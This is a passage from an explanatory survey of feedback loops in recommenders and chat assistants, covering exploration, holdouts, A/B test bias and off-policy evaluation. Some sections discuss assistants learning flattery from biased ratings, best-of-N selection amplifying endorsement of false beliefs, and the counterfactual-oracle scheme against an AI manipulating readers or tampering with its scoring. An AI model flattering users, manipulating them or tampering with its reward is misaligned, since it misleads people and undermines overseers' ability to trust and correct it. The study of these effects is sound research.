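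One simulation compared five recommenders, each choosing five of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. Interests degenerated fastest under the recommender that always chose the items whose appeal was growing fastest, followed by an "oracle" that knew the user's current interests exactly, Thompson sampling, UCB, and random choice. UCB tries every unseen item first and then favours items it has shown less often. In this model, exploration protects the user partly by making the recommender worse at serving current interests.

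The protection is not reliable. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the oracle's scores, interests degenerated faster, because the noise promoted items that had a stronger effect on interests than the ones the oracle had originally ranked highest. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process.

A growing supply of items helped more. If the pool gains five new items per step, as many as the user sees, the recommender never has to repeat anything. At that rate, degeneration stopped under random choice, UCB and Thompson sampling, but not under the two recommenders with exact knowledge. When the pool grew in proportion to the square root of time, degeneration stopped only under random choice and UCB. That pool holds 600 items after 10,000 steps, so the average item has been shown more than 80 times. Since Jiang and colleagues argue that only linear growth can rule out degeneration,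 the slower growth may only have delayed it beyond the end of the simulation.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. Their model includes this, along with a parameter for how steeply the chance of showing an item rises with its score. If two items' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one appears 73% of the time at a steepness of 0.5 and 98% of the time at a steepness of 2. They prove that, at any steepness, the preferences of a user who drifts towards what they see will keep growing stronger unless someone intervenes. In their simulations, steeper rankings concentrated faster on items resembling the user's initial tastes. Under steeper rankings, the tastes themselves grew stronger faster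 on film and song ratings, but more slowly on artificial data.

Their live experiment at Facebook tested demotion rather than exploration. It covered users for whom borderline nudity had made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw over a week. Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. So weakening a loop need not reduce engagement. However, Facebook had to decide beforehand what to demote, which isn't necessary when items are drawn at random.

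### Exploration on a live video platform

An ordinary A/B test hides much of the benefit of exploration because the control group benefits too. If the exploring group helps a new video get its first thousand likes, the recommender will also show it to the control group, and the models for both groups train on the same logs. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed experiments that keep the groups separate. The researchers, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, ran the experiments on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users.

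In one experiment, Su and colleagues divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the catalogue. For the treatment group, the platform reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had collected a set number of positive reactions, it lost access to those slots and competed in the normal ranking. The researchers counted only what happened after that point. The treatment group's catalogue produced 119% more videos with over 100 positive reactions in a week, and about 50% more with over ten million in three months, so exploration had found some lasting hits. The lead also widened over time, because creators in the treatment group responded by making more videos that found an audience.

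To test whether users benefit from a larger catalogue, Su and colleagues hid a random part of it from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, estimated by a model trained on survey answers, fell roughly in line with the size of the cut, and the loss grew over time. The researchers infer that enlarging the catalogue would raise satisfaction, but they tested only removal and warn that the gains may level off.

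Su and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on the feedback loop. They showed one group of users ordinary recommendations and another group recommendations chosen by Thompson sampling. They then trained one model on each group's logs and ran both models without exploration. The model trained on the exploratory logs satisfied users more, and its lead grew over three months. Since neither model was exploring by then, the advantage must have come from the data.

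Su and colleagues say that exploration often reduces engagement in the short term, but they give no figure for the loss. In the one test where they report the effect on users who were shown the exploratory recommendations, satisfaction rose. The test ran for six weeks with 0.3% of traffic in each group and used a form of Thompson sampling for ranking. Positive reactions to new videos increased by 1.2% to 2.6%. The exploration was much milder than with reserved slots. It raised the number of videos passing 100 positive reactions in a week by 5%, while reserved slots raised it by 119%. Su and colleagues suspect that users of short videos like new material, so the result may not hold for other products.

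### Comparing answers in chat

A feed can place one uncertain video among nine safe ones, but a chat assistant gives a single answer, so a user who gets an experimental one has no alternative. Developers can instead sample several answers to the same prompt and ask a user or a paid rater which is best.

Recent research on this kind of exploration is mostly about learning more from fewer comparisons. Several methods reviewed in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) add a bonus to the training objective that encourages the model to write more varied answers. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) propose collecting comparisons where the reward model is uncertain and the result would change what the assistant does. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the assistant's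 average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a full system built at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, a nine-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then predict which answer a rater would choose from each possible pair, and the rater sees the pair on which these predictions vary most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, "positive" and "Neutral" make an informative pair, but the system would learn nothing from a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a conventional method that used 200,000. Some of this gain came from updating the model after every 64 comparisons, not from exploration. The paper's thousandfold saving at a million comparisons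 is an extrapolation.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, rather than people, rated the comparisons and judged the final results. The experiment therefore measures how quickly an assistant learns to satisfy a given rater. If the rater rewards flattery, the assistant will presumably learn to flatter just as quickly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes another system for choosing comparisons, warns that such methods may amplify annotators' biases and that stronger reward models may make it easier to over-optimize for a flawed reward.

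Randomization doesn't correct a bias in the ratings. In the earlier business plan example, users gave praise more thumbs-up than corrections, even though equal numbers of people received each. Exploration would help only if the assistant had stopped offering corrections after a few ratings that were low by chance.

Exploration also needs answers that differ in the respect that matters. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which answers to everyday prompts they preferred, and had 21 language models answer the same prompts. People's preferences varied widely, but the models' English answers almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one reflecting traditional values. Raising the temperature,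 which makes the choice of each token more random, did not reliably help. Asking the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. This instruction, given to a single model, produced better data for learning people's differing preferences than independent samples from all 21 models.

Zhang and colleagues studied values, but candid answers can be missing in the same way. If an assistant criticises a bad business plan in 2% of its answers, at least one criticism will appear in 4% of pairs of samples and 28% of sets of 16. If it never criticises the plan, extra samples won't help. A developer could request one answer that argues against the plan, or have a person write it.

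Sampling more widely is risky if training then favours the highest-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the highest-scoring of N answers makes a trait more common if it is overrepresented at the top of the reward model's ranking, and that a larger N pushes the choice further towards the top. Suppose an assistant endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers and the reward model scores every endorsement above every correction. The highest-scoring of four answers is then an endorsement 59% of the time, and the highest-scoring of sixteen 97% of the time. The system of Asghari and colleagues trains partly on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 answers, so it would have this problem if its reward model had such a bias. If the reward model instead scored corrections above endorsements, the same selection would almost eliminate endorsements.

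A side-by-side comparison randomizes the answer but not the user's history with the assistant. If the assistant has told a user for three weeks that their plan is brilliant, and the user then chooses a compliment over a correction, the developer can't tell whether the user always liked praise or has come to expect it. The assistant's memory of those weeks may also have influenced both answers. To randomize the history as well, the developer would have to assign people to different versions of the assistant for weeks or months.

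### Advice about health and money

Exploration gives some people a worse option so that others can later have a better one. In a feed, the worse option may be a dull video, but a bad answer from a chat assistant could be disastrous for someone asking whether to stop taking a blood-pressure drug or put their savings into a friend's company. Randomizing even a small share of answers affects many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If 1% of them had asked a medical question each week, and OpenAI had randomized 5% of the answers, 250,000 people a week would have received a randomized answer.

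*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) describes a moral duty to improve one's understanding, rather than only act on it, as somewhat appealing. It treats medicine as a special case because people agree on the goals, findings usually carry over from one patient to another, and trials have established safeguards for participants. Product tests on chat assistants usually lack those safeguards. In financial advice, people also have different goals, such as security or growth.

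Platforms also find it hard to obtain consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which describes a system for fighting abuse on a social network, argues that people might behave differently if they knew they were in a study, and that volunteers might not represent everyone else. It also notes that recent studies of millions of Reddit, Facebook and Chrome users do not discuss consent. Chat developers have less of an excuse, because they can ask for consent when they offer two answers to compare, though the people who agree may still be unrepresentative.

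*Beyond ATE* (2025) warns that a good average result can hide groups whom the change harms, and that a test that assigns a fixed share of people to each version keeps giving some of them the inferior one until it ends. Adaptive methods such as Thompson sampling move people to the better version sooner, but they collect little data on the worse one, which makes harm to a small group harder to detect.

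Developers can avoid much of this conflict by not testing facts on live users. A pharmacist can say whether two drugs interact, so developers don't need to test a wrong answer on patients. They can randomize the tone, length or order of warnings among answers an expert has approved without exposing anyone to a known error. They can show riskier variants to paid raters, who won't act on them. But raters with no money at stake may judge a blunt answer differently from someone about to invest their savings.

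## Holdout populations

A *holdout population* is a randomly chosen group of people who never receive a system, or a particular update, that everyone else gets. A platform needs this group to learn how people behave without the feed's influence, because randomized exploration tests unfamiliar items on people whose tastes the feed may have been shaping for years.

Operators can compare the holdout group with everyone else to estimate the system's influence, for example on viewing time. This measurement does not weaken the feedback loop unless they act on it. They can also train the next model on the holdout group's behaviour, which the current model has not shaped, and this lowers the feedback gain directly.

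### Twitter's unranked timeline

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which listed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. It also assigned a random share of new accounts to this group. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* that the experiment was still running in 2020, when the group included nearly two million daily active accounts. They compared this group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline.

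Huszár and colleagues counted how many people in each group saw posts by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 100% means people with the ranked timeline were twice as likely to see a party's posts as people without it. Ranking amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167% in Canada, and Labour by 112% and the Conservatives by 176% in Britain. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. After Twitter changed owners, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues again found greater exposure for right-leaning accounts in ranked feeds, in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court*.

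These figures measure the whole effect of ranking, and retraining may account for only part of it. A model that Twitter had trained once in 2016 and never updated might also have favoured one party. To isolate the effect of the feedback loop, Twitter would have needed a third group with a ranking model that never learned from its own results.

Users in the holdout saw posts that people with ranked timelines had discovered and shared, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effect. Held-out users still received recommendations in search and notifications.

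Whether holdout users have ever used the ranked timeline matters if a feed's influence outlasts its use. *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) in which switching the ranked feed on moved users' political views to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. A platform that forms its holdout by switching off the ranking for existing users may therefore be comparing two groups that the ranking has already changed.

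Twitter kept the held-out users' data out of its training set, so the holdout group did not damp the training loop. But Twitter did test its models' predictions on these users and considered the results when deciding which features to release.

### Training on held-out people

The use of a holdout as a source of training data is clearer in medicine. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat early, and successful treatment then distorts the data used to train the next score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, and fewer of them fall ill. A new score trained on these women would underestimate the risk for others like them.

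Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also describe a patient who has a 50% risk of illness without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Suppose a score of 50% leads to full treatment and lower scores lead to proportionally less. Doctors who start with the correct score of 50% observe a risk of 10%, which becomes the next score. That score leads to little treatment and an observed risk of 42%. After more swings, the score settles at about 28%, and the patient gets just over half the treatment they need. In Hardt's terms, the feedback gain is −0.8, and 28% is a stable point.

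Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score for randomly chosen patients before each update, giving them ordinary medical care, and training the next score on them alone. These patients' outcomes don't depend on the current score, so the gain is zero and the next score is the correct 50%. Training on patients who received a score but no treatment is not enough, since doctors left them untreated partly because their scores were low.

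Held-out patients lose the benefit of the score. Suppose a perfect score would prevent one case of illness per 100 patients, and a score trained on *n* held-out patients would prevent 1/*n* fewer cases per patient. For a population of a million, the best holdout is 10,000 people. About 100 of them fall ill because their doctors lack the score, and errors in the score cause about 100 more cases among everyone else. A holdout of 1,000 or 100,000 would lead to about 1,010 extra cases in total. For a hundred million patients, the best holdout is 100,000, or 0.1% of the population, so a small percentage can be enough for a large platform.

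A hospital can observe whether a held-out patient falls ill, but a platform only learns how people react to the videos they see. It has to fill held-out users' feeds somehow, and any method has its own selection effects. Twitter, for example, could learn little from its unranked timeline about accounts that users did not follow. A platform could show held-out users random videos, but many would probably leave, and those who stayed would no longer be a random sample.

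### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the loop

An A/B test is a short holdout, but its two groups usually share training data, which is why Su and colleagues kept each group's data separate. The same problem arises in tests that don't involve exploration. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a new ranking that shows more long videos. Data from the users who see this ranking changes the predictions for long and short videos, and those predictions also affect what the control group sees.

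Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* and use formulas to show that it can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a new ranking explores more than the old one. Before either ranking trains on new data, people watch 19 minutes a day with the new ranking and 20 with the old. Training on data from the new ranking adds 7 minutes to either ranking, and training on data from the old one adds 4. Switching the whole platform to the new ranking would raise viewing from 24 minutes to 26.

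| Design of the test | New ranking | Old ranking | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole platform on one ranking | 26 | 24 | +2 |
| Users split, data pooled | 24.5 | 25.5 | −1 |
| Users split, separate data | 22.5 | 22 | +0.5 |
| Countries split, data pooled | 25.7 | 24.3 | +1.4 |

With pooled data, both rankings get the average benefit of 5.5 minutes, so the test measures only the loss from exploration. A *data-diverted* experiment, as Brennan and colleagues call it, avoids this by training each ranking only on its own users' data. It correctly shows whether exploration helps but underestimates the gain, because each ranking learns from half as much data. The last row assumes that the platform assigns each country to one ranking, and that 80% of the useful data about a viewer comes from that viewer's country.

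Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 rounds. In the worst cases, pooled data overstated how often people chose the recommended items by a factor of almost ten. Keeping the data separate reduced the bias, and so did splitting by clusters of similar users. At the settings they report, the most effective design divided both the users and the items between the groups, as Su and colleagues did on their video platform.

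Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the problem in a real experiment that promoted recently published content in some countries. Among countries without the promotion, those whose viewing overlapped more with the treated countries watched more of the new content. This suggests that data from the treated countries influenced recommendations elsewhere, though they acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

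Si's alternative keeps the pooled data but weights the records so that each model trains on the mix its own group would have produced. If 60% of the videos shown in the treatment group are long, compared with 20% in an equally large control group, the treatment model gives long videos a weight of 1.5 and short ones a weight of two thirds. This avoids discarding half the data, but the platform has to estimate how likely each group was to produce each record, which Brennan and colleagues consider difficult in practice.

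Separate or reweighted data make a test more accurate but do not damp the loop, because each model still learns from the reactions to its own recommendations, with the full feedback gain. The test also has to last for several rounds of retraining. At a gain of 1.2 per round, a feed that retrains daily would multiply an error by almost 13 in two weeks, or 14 rounds. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o compared two finished versions, so it could not measure the effect of training on the new version's ratings.

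### The counterfactual oracle

People in a holdout group still talk to people outside it and see what those people share. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a scheme that avoids this by withholding one answer at a time from everyone. They worry that a capable *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions, could manipulate its readers, for instance by making a prediction that comes true because people believe it.

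Their *counterfactual oracle* first records its answer. With a small probability, an *erasure event* then hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. If F is the outcome, o is the answer and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward can be written as

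R = −I(F − o)².

The oracle maximizes its expected reward by giving the value F would have, on average, if nobody read the answer. An unread answer can't affect F, so the oracle gets no extra reward for a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward. The scheme therefore removes both the feedback and the oracle's incentive to influence people.

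Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. If the network correctly predicts that a company would earn 6 without publication, the company earns 7.8 once people read the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions, but not for predictions that people read. By Hardt's formula, retraining on the published results would settle at a prediction of 10.5, and the company would then earn 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about profits after publication, but its own influence doesn't inflate its predictions.

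The scheme requires questions whose outcomes a machine can check even if nobody reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. Erasures must also be frequent enough to provide training data. If 1% of answers are erased, a thousand scored answers require about 100,000 questions.

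The oracle must also be unable to tamper with the scoring or predict which answers will count. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the scheme as ordinary supervised learning on randomly chosen questions, with labels the oracle cannot affect. A commenter on the post doubts this independence, because the labels and the scoring come from physical systems that a capable oracle might influence. According to the post, training may also produce a system that pursues something other than its score on the current question.

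Finally, people must not get a similar answer elsewhere. After an erasure, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could then learn to predict the effects of the second's answer. Another commenter on the post points out that several groups might run oracles without coordinating their erasures. When one group hides its answer, people can still read the others', and the oracles may learn from each other's influence. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. No one has to give up a real answer, but the result depends on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads the answer.

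Even if all these premises hold, the scheme can't score an answer that is useful only when someone reads it. Suppose an assistant predicts that 500 homes will flood, and the town builds barriers that save most of them. The prediction was useful because it described what would have happened without the warning, and a machine could have checked it if it had been erased before anyone read it. But if a user asks how to fix a business plan and never sees the answer, the plan goes ahead unchanged, and its success or failure can't be used to judge the advice. The scheme could train an assistant to predict whether the plan will fail without help, but not to learn which advice helps, because advice only works by influencing the person who reads it.

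### Holding out users of a chat assistant

To form a holdout group for a chat assistant, a developer has to keep some users on an older version or show answers to people who don't normally use the assistant, because people without an assistant have no answers to rate. A feed's holdout group can still use the app without receiving recommendations.

Ratings from users of an old version would limit amplification but would not remove that version's errors. In Hardt's formula, a model trained only on these users' data tends towards αf* plus β times the old model. At a gain of 1.2, each new model's error is 1.2 times the old version's, whereas under ordinary retraining the error would keep growing from round to round.

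Developers sometimes keep old versions available, but to users who choose them rather than to a random sample. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Only paying subscribers could choose between models. OpenAI continued to retire older models in May, including o3 and GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes a small group of GPT-4o users who begged Altman to keep it, one of whom wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. These users can't serve as a control group because they chose the model for the qualities a developer would want to study. No developer appears to have published results from a long-term randomized holdout of a chat assistant.

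Such a holdout would also be hard to interpret, because people change what they ask. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, imagines two models that both write usable routine emails 90% of the time. The newer model writes excellent ones more often, so more of its users go on to try harder requests. It succeeds on 70% of those, and the older model on 30%. Over two requests, the older model succeeds 87% of the time and the newer one 81%, although the newer model is at least as good on both kinds of request. The opposite error is also possible, since users may have learned from the old model not to ask for things the new one does well. Developers can partly correct for this by giving both models the same prompts, but they then can't measure how each model changes what people ask.

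Raters who have never used the assistant would avoid some of these problems. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. This suggests that regular users are a poor substitute for new ones, even if the developer turns off the assistant's memory.

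New raters may form habits quickly. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found in chat logs that users' earliest interactions strongly predicted some of their later wording, while longer-term adaptation had no significant effect. A developer would therefore need a steady supply of new people, and moving existing users to another model might not undo their habits. New raters' judgements would also still reflect any liking for praise they already had.

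People who have never used a particular assistant may still have used its rivals, read text it helped to write, or heard from friends what a good answer looks like. Li assumes that users' conversations are independent, but acknowledges that this fails when users learn from each other. Rival assistants pose the same problem as uncoordinated oracles. If they all train on similar ratings, people denied access to one can still encounter the shared style through the others.

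This contamination harms a holdout more as a measurement than as a source of labels. Suppose held-out people receive 40% of the assistant's influence indirectly. Comparing them with users would then reveal only 60% of it, and the developer couldn't tell how much was missing. But training on the held-out people's ratings would still cut a gain of 1.2 to 0.48, and the gain would stay below 1 unless they received more than 83% of the influence.

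A holdout may also deny people a safety improvement. If a developer learns that an old version encourages delusions or gives dangerous medical advice, it can't justify keeping people on it for an experiment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout is impossible where withholding a risk score from even one person is unacceptable, and consider holdouts easier to defend for minor conditions. A chat developer can't separate low-risk users from high-risk ones in this way, because the same person may ask about a recipe one day and an overdose the next.

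The developer could instead give a random 1% of users a version that differs only in being trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so everyone would still get the same safety fixes. Comparing the two groups over several releases would show how much the ratings change the assistant and its users. The held-out group would also supply ratings from people who had not been using a version trained to please them. The developer would have to train and test a second model for every release.

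## Counterfactual and off-policy evaluation

A holdout or an exploration test can take months, and some people get worse service in the meantime. *Off-policy evaluation* instead uses a platform's existing records to estimate how a different policy, the *target policy*, would have performed. The estimate is *counterfactual* because another policy, the *logging policy*, made the choices in those records. Engineers can also train a new model on records reweighted as they are for this evaluation, which removes some of the old model's influence from the data.

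### The inverse-propensity estimator

Suppose a platform chooses at random between two items, showing item A in 90% of views and item B in 10%. In 1,000 views, A gets 90 clicks from 900 views and B gets 20 clicks from 100. The platform wants to know how many clicks it would have had if it had shown B 90% of the time. The *inverse-propensity estimator* gives the answer as

V = (1/n) Σ r × π(a|x)/μ(a|x).

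The sum runs over the n records. In each record, r is the reward (1 for a click and 0 otherwise), a is the item, and x is what the platform knew about the visitor. The *propensity* μ(a|x) is the logging policy's probability of choosing that item, and π(a|x) is the target policy's probability of choosing it.

A click on A therefore counts as 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and a click on B counts as 0.9/0.1, or 9. The estimate is (90/9 + 20 × 9)/1,000 = 0.19 clicks per view, compared with 0.11 under the logging policy. The platform could get the same figure here from the two click rates, but the weights become useful when visitors differ and the policy treats them differently.

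The estimate is trustworthy because the platform chose at random. Without randomization, logs can be very misleading. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from the search engine Bing, where the researchers examined whether a strong advertisement at the top of the page helps the one below it. Users clicked on the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when Bing predicted many clicks for the top one, and 6.2% of the time when it predicted few. But the order reversed when the researchers split the pages by the predicted click rate of the second advertisement. When that prediction was low, users clicked on the second advertisement 4.8% of the time below a strong top advertisement and 5.1% below a weak one. When it was high, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%.

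The likely explanation is that people looking to buy something click more on every advertisement. Another hidden factor could reverse the result again. If Bing had chosen the top advertisement at random, the user's intentions could not have affected the choice.

### Overlap and variance

The estimator also needs *overlap*: the logging policy must sometimes choose whatever the target policy would choose. Random traffic provides this. If B never appeared, there is nothing to reweight, and if it appeared only rarely, the estimate is unreliable. Suppose the logging policy shows B once in 1,000 views, and that view has a weight of 900. The estimate is about 0.91 clicks per view if the visitor clicks and about 0.01 otherwise.

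Even in the original example, each click on B adds 0.009 to the estimate, so a few chance clicks can change it noticeably. The standard error is about 0.040. Showing the target policy to 1,000 live visitors would give a standard error of 0.012, so the platform needs about ten times as many logged views to get the same precision.

*Clipping* reduces this noise by limiting the weights, but introduces bias. With a cap of 5, the estimate in the example falls from 0.19 to 0.11. Bottou and colleagues instead discard records whose weights exceed a limit, and calculate how much the missing part could add to the estimate. A limit of 5 would discard every view of B. The remaining records contribute 0.01 clicks per view, and the missing 90% of the target policy's views could add between 0 and 0.9. A range this wide means that the platform has explored B too little, and that collecting more data in the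 same way would help little.

*Self-normalization* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This helps when the logging policy happens to show an item more often than its propensity implies. Suppose the platform shows B 120 times instead of the expected 100, and both click rates stay the same. The ordinary estimate rises to 0.226, while the self-normalized estimate barely changes.

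A *doubly robust* estimator, which Dudík, Langford and Li described in 2011, starts with a model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. Suppose a model predicts click rates of 10% for A and 15% for B, so the target policy would get 0.145 clicks per view. In the logs, B got 20 clicks where the model predicted 15. The five extra clicks, with a weight of 9, add 0.045 clicks per view, raising the estimate to 0.19. The estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the model's predictions are right. The method reduces noise most when the model can predict individual reactions well, which is difficult with clicks.

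| Estimator (true value 0.19) | B shown 100 times, 20 clicks | B shown 120 times, 24 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.190 | 0.226 |
| Weights capped at 5 | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Self-normalized | 0.190 | 0.192 |
| Doubly robust | 0.190 | 0.199 |

### Reweighting in recommender systems

Ignoring propensities can make the worse of two recommenders look better. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with film ratings. People mostly rate films they like, so low ratings are missing from the data. The researchers filled in a complete table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then revealed 5% of it, favouring high ratings. One simulated recommender mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook some four-star films for five-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. On the revealed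 ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the first recommender seemed far more accurate. With inverse-propensity weights, the estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

Weights also improved training on real data. Yahoo users rated songs they chose themselves, giving more than 300,000 ratings, and 5,400 of these users also rated ten random songs each. Weighted training cut the mean squared error on the random songs from 1.891 to 0.989. In a smaller test with 290 people shopping for coats, the error fell from 1.202 to 1.093. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to help estimate the Yahoo propensities, so the method needed a little random data. However, the bias in these ratings came from users choosing what to rate, and the experiment covered only one round of training.

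YouTube's logs came from several recommenders, some of which the researchers could not control, so nobody had recorded the propensities. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) trained an extra part of their neural network to estimate the propensities from the logged choices.

"Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System" first reports a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, with logs that favoured the least valuable. Uncorrected training learned to choose each item in proportion to its value times its frequency in the logs, so it chose the best item less than 5% of the time. Training that weighted the logged examples to correct for this bias learned to choose the best item every time. Without the correction, an early advantage can also persist. If the old model showed one of two equally good videos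 ten times as often as the other, the new model would do the same, and so would its successors.

In a live test on YouTube, the weights nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the set of videos the old model favoured. Watch time did not change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos. The test lasted only days, and almost all the training data came from users of the old model. The test therefore shows that reweighting counteracts selection in one round, but not what happens when a reweighted model trains on its own logs for months.

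The standard weights train a recommender to find the single best video, but YouTube recommends several at once. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of random draws that fill the page and π is a video's chance in each draw. With K = 16, a video with a 1% chance per draw gets a multiplier of about 14. A video with a 30% chance, which already appears on 99.7% of pages, gets 0.08, so training almost stops promoting it and can promote other videos instead.

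This version increased watch time by 0.85% over the standard weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains do not simply add up, because each improvement became the baseline for the next test. When Chen and colleagues loosened the clipping by raising the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that the looser cap let the model overfit to a few videos that had done well by chance.

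*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) applies the idea over many rounds. Its method, CAFL, weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that the previous model recommended that item. Standard weights fail if a platform never recommends the same film to a user twice, because this probability drops to zero after the first recommendation. CAFL then uses the user's rating from the round in which the film appeared.

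In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier method. In two other simulated environments, it also predicted ratings better than uncorrected retraining, though usually not as well as a model trained on random recommendations. CAFL made users' recommendations less alike in one environment but more alike in the other. Training on random recommendations also made them more alike in the second environment, so the feedback loop did not cause the similarity there.

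How much weighting lowers the feedback gain depends on what the platform counts as the action. Suppose people click on a documentary and a clip at the same rates, 10% of the time at the top of the page and 4% further down. The old model puts the clip at the top in 90% of its showings and the documentary in 10%, so their recorded click rates are 9.4% and 4.6%. Weights based only on how often each video appeared do not change this difference. If the action includes the position, and the platform reweights both videos to an equal mix of positions, both rates are 7%. In Hardt's recursion, this would remove the display bonus and reduce the gain to zero.

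### People the old policy has changed

Reweighting corrects the selection effect, but it cannot correct ratings from people whom the system has already changed, because the old policy shaped the recorded reward.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant has praised 90% of its users' business plans for a year and corrected the rest. When these users first arrived, they gave a thumbs-up to 6% of corrections and 5% of praise. After a year, the figures are 3% and 8%. The developer considers a policy that corrects 90% of plans instead. With exact propensities and unlimited data, off-policy evaluation predicts a thumbs-up for 3.5% of answers, compared with 7.5% under the old policy. This is accurate for the first day after the switch. But among new users, the new policy would earn 5.9% and the old one 5.1%. The developer keeps the old policy because the current logs cover only users whose reactions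 that policy has already changed.

The recommender studies exclude this kind of influence by assumption. Krauth and colleagues assume that a user's response to a given recommendation stays the same over time. In their causal diagram, tastes affect ratings but recommendations do not affect tastes. They suggest letting tastes vary over time in the model, but this extension would track changes in taste without showing how much of the change the recommender caused. Bottou and colleagues ask how Bing would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They offer a separate method for predicting how a small change would shift a system already in equilibrium.

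In principle, a developer could reweight each user's whole history instead of single answers. Users who happened to receive many corrections would then stand in for people living under the new policy. This requires randomization from each user's first day, and the weights become extremely large. If the old policy corrects 10% of plans and the new one 90%, someone who submits a plan every day for a month and always gets a correction has a weight of 9³⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, and in practice the logs contain no such user.

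Chen and colleagues start with a weight of this kind for a sequence of recommendations, then keep only the ratio for the current one, accepting a slight bias to avoid a huge variance. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that multiplies the ratios over several steps to avoid the extra bias from ignoring differences in how often each policy brings users into a given state. Engineers cannot compute those differences in practice. However, the product can become very large or very small over a long session.

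### The weight of a whole answer

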